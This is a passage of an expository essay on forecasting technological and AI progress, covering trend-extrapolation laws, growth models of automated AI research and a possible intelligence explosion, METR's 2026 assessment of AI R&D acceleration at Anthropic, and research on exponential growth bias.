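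Evidence could decide between the two views if both sides agreed on a measure in advance. Computing is the best candidate because its performance can be compared across different kinds of machine. According to *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014), Modis's S-curve for computers levels off at a value of $10^{25}$, while Kurzweil predicts $10^{50}$ or more. The difference is at least 83 doublings, or 166 years at one doubling every two years.

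We should get useful evidence much sooner, when something has to replace silicon transistors. Kurzweil's view implies that computing per dollar will keep growing at least as fast through that change, while Modis's view implies that it will grow more slowly. The evidence so far is mixed. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, but *The future of growth* finds that the rate of improvement has been declining since about 2005.

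Physical limits don't help much with forecasts for the next few decades. The same essay cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that computing power could double every two years for about 250 years before it reached the theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram computer. Kurzweil agrees that growth must end eventually, and says that he and Modis disagree only about when.

### Testing forecasts on dozens of technologies

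Famous cases make a poor sample because people remember trends that lasted unusually long or ended dramatically. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues instead collected every suitable series they could find. The data cover yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and computer memory, over periods of 10 to 39 years.

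Researchers tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to a past year and comparing it with what happened next. One law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

Wright's law made the best forecasts. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If cost falls as $e^{-at}$ and cumulative production rises as $e^{gt}$, then cost is proportional to production raised to the power $-a/g$, which is Wright's law. Their forecasts differ only when production stops growing exponentially. Costs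 would then keep falling at the same pace under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such a forecast is likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. If a shortage pushes up the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Nothing pulls the price back to the old trend line, so shocks accumulate.

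To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they took the latest value and added $\tau$ times the average yearly change over the past $m$ years. With the estimated drift written as $\hat\mu$, the forecast error is

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \text{the sum of } \tau \text{ future shocks}$$

The shocks are independent in the simplest version, so their variances add up to $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$, and multiplying the drift by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. The total is

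$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Future shocks contribute most of the uncertainty in short forecasts. Uncertainty about the drift contributes as much when a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back ($\tau = m$), and it dominates beyond that. The formula needs a further correction if $K$ is estimated from only a few years of data.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with forecast length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. They chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, so some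 agreement between the model and the errors was guaranteed, but a single value worked for nearly all 20 forecast lengths.

Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some trends were fading. But few technologies had enough years of data to test this.

Their example is the price of solar modules, with a drift of −0.10, a $K$ of 0.15 and 33 years of data. In 2013 a watt of capacity cost $0.82. For 2030, which is 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is $0.82 \times e^{-1.7}$, or about $0.15. With independent shocks, the standard deviation of the error would be $0.15\sqrt{17 + 17^2/33}$, or 0.76. Allowing for linked shocks raises it to 1.03. An error of one standard deviation then multiplies or divides the price by about 2.8. The same calculation for other years gives:

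| Year | Middle forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | 5% |

As forecasts look further ahead, the range of likely prices widens in percentage terms. The chance of no progress at all falls, however, because for a steady trend the expected fall in price grows faster than the forecast error. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that the price will fall but very unsure how far.

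Technologies whose costs fell faster were also harder to predict. A technology whose log cost fell by 0.10 a year typically had a $K$ of about 0.10, while one whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year had a $K$ of about 0.40. If the same holds for AI, forecasts of its rapid trends should have wide margins of error.

The sample is less informative about how long trends last. Many of the series end because the records end. The data on chemicals, for example, came from a book published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond also left out the 13 technologies without clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. The measured errors include sudden changes of trend, but the model does not estimate when one will happen.

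### Lindy's law

Lindy's law gives a probability that a trend will end. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied it to AI as a default for people who don't trust more detailed models.

The calculation assumes that we come across a trend at a random point in its life. If $f$ is the fraction of its life that has passed, $f$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is $t$ years old will last $t/f$ years in all. It ends within the next $s$ years if $t/f$ is less than $t + s$, or in other words if $f$ is greater than $t/(t+s)$. The probability of this is

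$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(2+7), or 22%. That leaves a 78% chance that it lasts at least two more years, lower than the 90% that both imaginary forecasters gave the time-horizon trend.

The median is seven more years, so the trend is as likely to last longer than that as to end sooner. It has a 25% chance of lasting more than 21 further years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 63. The average under this rule is infinite, because the chances of lasting even longer shrink too slowly, so Alexander is wrong to say also that the trend should last another seven years "on average".

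The answer depends heavily on when the trend is supposed to have started:

| Trend and starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth in computing, through all its paradigms | over 100 years | under 2% |
| AI progress, counted from 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| AI progress, counted from 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

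Alexander mentions both 2017 and 2019, and calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary. He also describes the rule as a way to forecast when a trend will next change shape, counting from its last change. By that description, the last row is the right one if time horizons really did start to grow faster in 2024. But the next change could be another acceleration, so when the rule gives a 50% chance of a change, the chance that progress slows is lower.

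People also don't come across trends at random. They tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. In 1976, after seventy years of airspeed records, the rule would have given just under a 3% chance that the trend would end within two years. The trend did end, but one such case doesn't refute a probability. Testing the rule would require listing trends before knowing how they turned out, then recording how long each one lasted.

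Alexander's examples of bad forecasts have a similar problem, because in all three the forecasters expected a trend to level off too early. Besides the solar forecasts and the S-curve fitted to METR's data, he cites United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *The future of growth* points out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965, roughly twice today's rate. Extending that rate would have given a forecast more than double today's actual output.

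The rule also ignores everything known about a trend's causes. In the United States, 92% of people are already online, so internet use could rise by even one percentage point a year for only eight more years. Yet Lindy's law gives it at least an even chance of rising for thirty more, because it has already been rising for more than thirty. Alexander prefers to reason from causes where they are understood. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for something faster. He notes that AI forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, and those who model this in detail think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. Forecasters know much less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models work better.

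## What would make progress speed up, hold steady or fade?

A forecast based on causes, unlike one based on Lindy's law, has to explain why each advance makes the next one easier or harder. Fisher and Severini assume that innovations and bottlenecks both become more common as technology advances. They also assume that each innovation is harder to create than the last but adds more, because it builds on more technology. Under these assumptions, technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, grows steadily if the two keep pace, and speeds up if innovations grow faster. They call this last case the singularity world.

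In the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, these outcomes correspond roughly to an exponent $r$ below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. None has to be permanent, and Fisher and Severini allow for cycles in which progress speeds up and slows down again. They cite early evidence that industries with little innovation hold back other industries that depend on them. Nobody can count bottlenecks across a whole economy, so economists describe the same process with two numbers they can try to estimate.

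### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is again the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant. Dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. When two teams pursue the same idea, the second adds little. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the growth rate produced by the same number of researchers falls by 24% each time technology doubles.

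With a fixed number of researchers and a positive $\beta$, growth therefore fades. It can stay constant only if research labour keeps growing, and the two rates are then linked:

$$\text{growth of technology} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of research labour}$$

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, according to Fisher and Severini. Research productivity is the growth achieved per unit of research effort, so at that rate effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, a 14-fold increase over half a century. The paper found declines in research productivity for computer chips, farming and cancer.

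Fisher and Severini present this as a problem for people who expect progress to accelerate. It is also compatible with steady growth if research effort keeps rising fast enough. But the number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever, so the forecast depends on whether something else can do their work.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do, and let $A$ measure how efficiently it runs. If $A$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then $L = CA$, where $C$ is the amount of computing power (compute) devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

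$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Technology now supplies its own researchers. With compute held constant, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the percentage growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and fades if it is smaller. Here is how that works out if the first doubling takes a year:

| | $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ | $\lambda = \beta$ | $\lambda = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.6$ |
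|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Time taken by the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

In the first column, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In the last column, growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling.

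Researchers summarise the two exponents in different ways and, confusingly, use the letter $r$ for both. For Ord, $r$ is the exponent on $A$, which is $1+\lambda-\beta$. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which they call the returns to research effort. If we keep $r$ for the exponent and write $\rho$ (rho) for the ratio, then

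$$r = 1 + \beta(\rho - 1)$$

Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but only the exponent shows how fast it accelerates. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, $\rho$ is 1.5 and each doubling is 13% shorter than the last. If $\lambda$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 0.8, $\rho$ is still 1.5, but each doubling is 24% shorter than the last.

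For technology as a whole, the figure from Bloom and colleagues points towards fading. If technology grows by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years, while research productivity halves every 13. With no duplicated effort ($\lambda = 1$), $\beta$ is 35/13, or about 2.7, and $\rho$ is about 0.4. Even if AI did all the research, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last. This calculation holds compute constant, whereas a growing economy could build more computers. Still, it suggests that better software alone could drive an explosion only in a field where ideas get harder to find much more slowly than usual.

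Automation would also bring a sudden increase in research labour, whatever the exponents are. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so this could replace the daily work of about 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

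If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, progress would become 40 times as fast even with a $\lambda$ of 0.4. After that jump, each doubling would take longer than the last. The equation is doubtful over such a range, since economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available.

### Estimates for AI research

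The main evidence on AI comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of $\rho$ between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above 1, which suggests that growth would accelerate under full automation. But the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1, at which growth would fade.

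Averaged over the subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, so they add up nine:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

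Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. By that point, software would be roughly 500 times as efficient as at the start, so the forecast also depends on that much improvement being possible.

The starting speed is uncertain too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, uses a more conservative estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The first doubling would then take 7.6 months, and the tenfold acceleration about 29 months.

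A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the version of the equation that Ord uses, $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Perhaps large groups of AI researchers benefit from one another's work. The estimate may also include the effect of something else that grew at the same time. If $\lambda$ is reduced to 1 and the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ stays the same, $\beta$ falls to 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. If $\beta$ stays at 1.01 instead, there is no acceleration.

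Compute is the most likely hidden cause. It grew rapidly over the same period as research labour, so it is hard to tell from the data which one improved software. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little. If growing compute made past software advances possible, $\rho$ would be lower once compute stopped growing, which is the case the estimate is meant to describe.

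Ho and Whitfill's estimates could also be wrong in either direction because they measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This count can leave out contributors from neighbouring fields or include people who contributed nothing. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's first stage of training, and counting them would raise $\rho$.

The meaning of $A$ poses a further problem. The data measure how efficiently AI can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model works. More efficient training could produce a better model instead of more copies, and nobody knows how many mediocre researchers are worth one brilliant one. Ord therefore calls the standard model a "labour explosion" and sees it as a lower bound, because AI could also make AI more intelligent.

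### Compute, data and slow work

The equation with AI labour leaves out several things that research needs, including compute for experiments to test ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, who found that an explosion driven by software is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the compute used in the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Developers can then use the freed compute for larger training runs, which in turn require larger experiments.

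Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods might extend these predictions. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

Hardware has also contributed a large share of past progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computers deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware. If the hardware stock stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 2.2 times as fast as before to keep up that pace.

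A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Fisher and Severini add the risk of "model collapse", in which models trained on AI-generated text gradually lose the information that came from people. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that learning from human examples won't produce better-than-human results.

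Both objections are weaker where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from which of their own attempts succeed. AI research partly fits this pattern, because an AI can change a program and quickly test whether it runs better. Biology mostly doesn't fit, because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. An explosion could therefore be confined to fields with fast feedback, at least at first.

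Tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress more as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, and people do the remaining 20% at their usual pace. The whole job then takes 28% as long, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time at all, the job would be only five times as fast. If people's share fell to 5%, that limit would rise to 20 times.

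The outcome therefore depends on how quickly that share shrinks. Davidson, who in 2021 estimated the probability of explosive economic growth, worked with colleagues on a 2026 model of automated research in software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, sufficiently fast automation could trigger an explosion despite the remaining bottlenecks. They add that there are no data yet on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow research.

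Other work takes time however capable the researchers are. Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training, or by reaching the same capability with less training, but it is unclear how much time either method can save. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software eventually doubles in efficiency about every two weeks. If every gain required a new three-month training run, each model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before to keep that pace.

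### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's analysis centres on this waiting time. He calls it the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Real AI systems improve in steps, but Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next.

If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if $A$ goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million at equal intervals, its percentage growth rate keeps rising.

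Even a continuous equation can produce such growth. Ord's example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\ln A \qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}$$

Kurzweil preferred a curve that grows faster than exponentially but always stays finite to a hyperbola, because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Such growth is rare in continuous equations, and a small amount of duplicated effort could turn it into something slower. When improvement comes in steps, however, a strong enough feedback loop normally produces it.

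Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research that keeps computers improving. Each doubling of computer speed makes these systems work twice as fast, so if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The formula reaches infinity after four years.

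Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 46.5 months, almost exactly as before. After that, speed doubles once a month and growth is exponential again, at about 4,000-fold a year. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but anyone responding to the technology would hardly notice the difference in the first four years.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops take decades, such as replacing the machines that print advanced chips. Developing better ways to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the whole system, and their improvement would soon level off if the model stayed the same.

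He therefore considers a sequence of phases plausible. First, human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth. Then, as AI takes over more of their work, each cycle becomes shorter and growth speeds up. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit. Most of the harm or benefit from the second phase, the intelligence explosion, could come before anyone learned where that limit was.

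The analysis doesn't show how long that phase would last. Ord also points out that returns over a finite period can't show whether a process would run to infinity, because that depends on how the steps continue to behave without end. In practice, it is more useful to measure how long each cycle takes now and whether cycles are getting shorter.

### What METR found at Anthropic

All of these models describe research that AI does alone, which no company has achieved yet. But AI already does part of the work, and researchers have begun to measure the effect. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR saw test results for unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),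 a Spanish-language news report, says that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR estimated from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

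METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. At that share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Employees told METR that AI contributed mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously.

Employees' own estimates are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do if they spend the time saved waiting for experiments.

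Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output rose by less than that because coding is only part of research. Using several standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. This conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of the code, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

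A temporary jump could also look like lasting acceleration. Before METR's report appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have gained a lot at once by training a much larger model. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests it was about five times as large. Todd found this explanation more plausible than a feedback loop. A company can't repeat such a jump every few months, so progress would soon return to its earlier pace.

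TheZvi says this was a reasonable reading of the released models, but that the unreleased ones don't fit it. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had published the lower figure with its Haiku 5.5 model. The unreleased models therefore strengthen the case for a lasting change of pace, but outsiders can't test them.

Progress had also sped up before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to models trained to reason step by step. The first of these models appeared in 2024, within METR's earlier comparison period, so their arrival doesn't by itself explain why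 progress became faster still after October 2025. But METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025.

Besides the gap between benchmarks and real work, METR has reason to doubt the estimate because progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would make current progress look fast. But the estimate may soon be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

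METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

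METR has some independence from Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. It has also contradicted Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

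METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the year ahead. This is directly relevant to the frictions that Chan and colleagues describe, but METR had little confidence in its assessment because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information.

### Is the loop strong enough?

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and then stops improving their work, progress continues at twice the old speed. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising because each new model helps more than the last. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) forecasts superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls this forecast a naive extrapolation. She also believes that Anthropic has already met its own threshold for a twofold acceleration.

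Naam, who used companies' internal results to argue that benchmarks overstate progress, thinks the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for an explosion. Even if he is right about today's loop, whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the loop is getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, the gap would close in two to three and a half years. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision has grown much faster than that, from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. But that share measures who does the work, and AI would naturally take over the easiest work first, so it could rise quickly without the loop becoming much stronger.

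The economists Garicano and Imas emphasise diminishing returns instead. Their objection would apply even if research were fully automated, because it concerns how much each additional researcher, human or AI, can find. It is strongest if AI research resembles the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied and weakest if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are right, though the intervals around those estimates are wide enough to include both possibilities.

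Cunningham and colleagues set a clearer test in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) by asking when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, conclude that the productivity gains so far are below the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

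METR's findings don't show that Anthropic has passed this test. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute could still have grown at its usual rate. To estimate roughly how much that matters, suppose Anthropic's index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that Genewein and colleagues' growth rates apply to the company. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and hardware grows as before, software must be improving about three times as fast as before. If hardware then stopped growing, software improvements alone would increase effective compute 26-fold a year, compared with 11-fold a year before the acceleration.

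On those assumptions, progress without new hardware would still be faster than it was in 2025. It would keep accelerating only if each new model increased AI's contribution, and it would slow down if software advances depended on more compute. A company could test this by holding one research group's compute constant and measuring whether its progress sped up or slowed down as it received better models.

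## How do people misjudge exponential growth?

Most people who judge exponential growth by intuition underestimate it because they treat it as closer to linear than it is, an error called exponential growth bias. Even someone who knew exactly how fast AI was improving could therefore make a poor forecast by misjudging how much that growth adds up to over time.

The mistake is easiest to see when a contract fixes the rate. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022) give the example of a $1,000 loan at 10% monthly compound interest. Someone who multiplies 10% by twelve expects to owe $2,200 after a year, but the debt is $3,138. A borrower who pays $100 every month covers only the interest and still owes $1,000 at the end of the year.

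### Two models of the error

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out several formulas for what people believe. In one, which the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff proposed in 2016, a person's forecast is a weighted average of exponential and linear growth:

$$b(t) = \theta A_0(1+g)^t + (1-\theta)A_0(1+gt)$$

$A_0$ is today's level, $g$ is the growth rate per period, and $b(t)$ is the level the person expects after $t$ periods. The weight $\theta$ (theta) is 1 for an unbiased person and 0 for someone who thinks growth is linear.

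Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman's model, from 2009, keeps growth exponential but slows it down:

$$b(t) = A_0(1+g)^{\varphi t}$$

Here $\varphi$ (phi) is 1 for an unbiased person and lower for a biased one. Suppose a technology starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and everyone in the table knows this:

| Years ahead | Unbiased | Levy–Tasoff, $\theta = 0.5$ | Stango–Zinman, $\varphi = 0.5$ | Fully linear |
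|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 32 | 19 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 517 | 32 | 9.3 |

The forecasts start out close together. By year 20, the Levy–Tasoff forecast is half the true value, but it never falls below half because half of the forecast grows at the true rate. The Stango–Zinman forecaster expects ten years of growth to take twenty, and the error in that forecast keeps growing.

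Real answers can be much further off. In a March 2020 experiment, Schonger and Sele told Swiss students that 974 people in a country had caught a disease and that the number was growing by 26% a day. They asked the students to estimate, without a calculator, how many people would have caught it after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000. Linear growth would give about 8,600, so in the Levy–Tasoff model the median student has a $\theta$ of only 0.006. In the Stango–Zinman model, the median student has a $\varphi$ of 0.39, as if they thought the disease grew by 9.5% a day.

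The students did better with a disease that grew by 9% a day. The median answer was 5,000 and the correct one about 12,900, which gives a $\theta$ of 0.15 and a $\varphi$ of 0.63. The same students look far more biased when growth is faster, so neither number is a fixed trait that we could measure once and use to correct a person's other forecasts.

The formulas describe people's answers but not how they reached them. When the psychologists Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants how they had made their estimates, about a third had just multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, according to Teichman and Zamir. Others had also added something for compounding, usually too little, and some had guessed. In Levy and Tasoff's survey, 15% of people gave answers the model doesn't cover, either below linear growth or above the correct figure.

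### From air pollution to duckweed

The classic experiment is *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), by William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. As Teichman and Zamir describe it, participants saw an air pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict the value for 1979. Others had to say when it would reach 25,000 if nobody did anything about the pollution. The researchers counted 25,000 and 1979 as the correct answers. In some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Neither forecasting every year in turn nor seeing the data as a graph helped.

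*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) uses this study as an example of famous evidence that shouldn't be trusted blindly. One criticism, which Teichman and Zamir pass on, is that the series isn't exactly exponential. The five values are close to the first five powers of $e$, which would give about 22,000 in 1979. The difference hardly matters, because most participants answered below 2,500. A more serious criticism is that pollution doesn't have to grow exponentially, so a participant who expected its growth to slow was making a different assumption, not necessarily an arithmetic error. Teichman and Zamir think the later research survives this criticism, which seems right for experiments that state the growth rate.

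Wagenaar later tested other ways of showing growth. In a 1979 experiment, he and Han Timmers showed participants a computer screen on which small squares representing duckweed gradually covered a pond, and asked them to predict when the pond would be full. Their predictions were too late. Many people make the same error in a well-known puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. Asked when the patch covered half the lake, they say day 24, but the answer is day 47.

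Wagenaar and Timmers also found that people forecast better from fewer data points. Forecasts from the series 3, 20, 148 were higher and more accurate than forecasts from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, although both series covered the same period. Large jumps make the growth easier to notice. If this carries over to technology, someone who follows every new AI model may find progress less striking than someone who checks every two years.

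### Misjudging a pandemic

Covid-19 let researchers study the bias while participants were living through exponential growth. But for *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) searched five databases and found only about a dozen studies of the bias in infectious disease.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the past five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. They overestimated the number of cases on the first three days and underestimated it on the last two, so their estimates were close to a straight line.

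Conservatives estimated flatter growth than liberals did, with higher figures for the early days. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, though a correlation with political views can't show that the remarks caused it. This part of the study also tested what people believed about the recent past, which depends on the news they had seen as well as how they think about growth.

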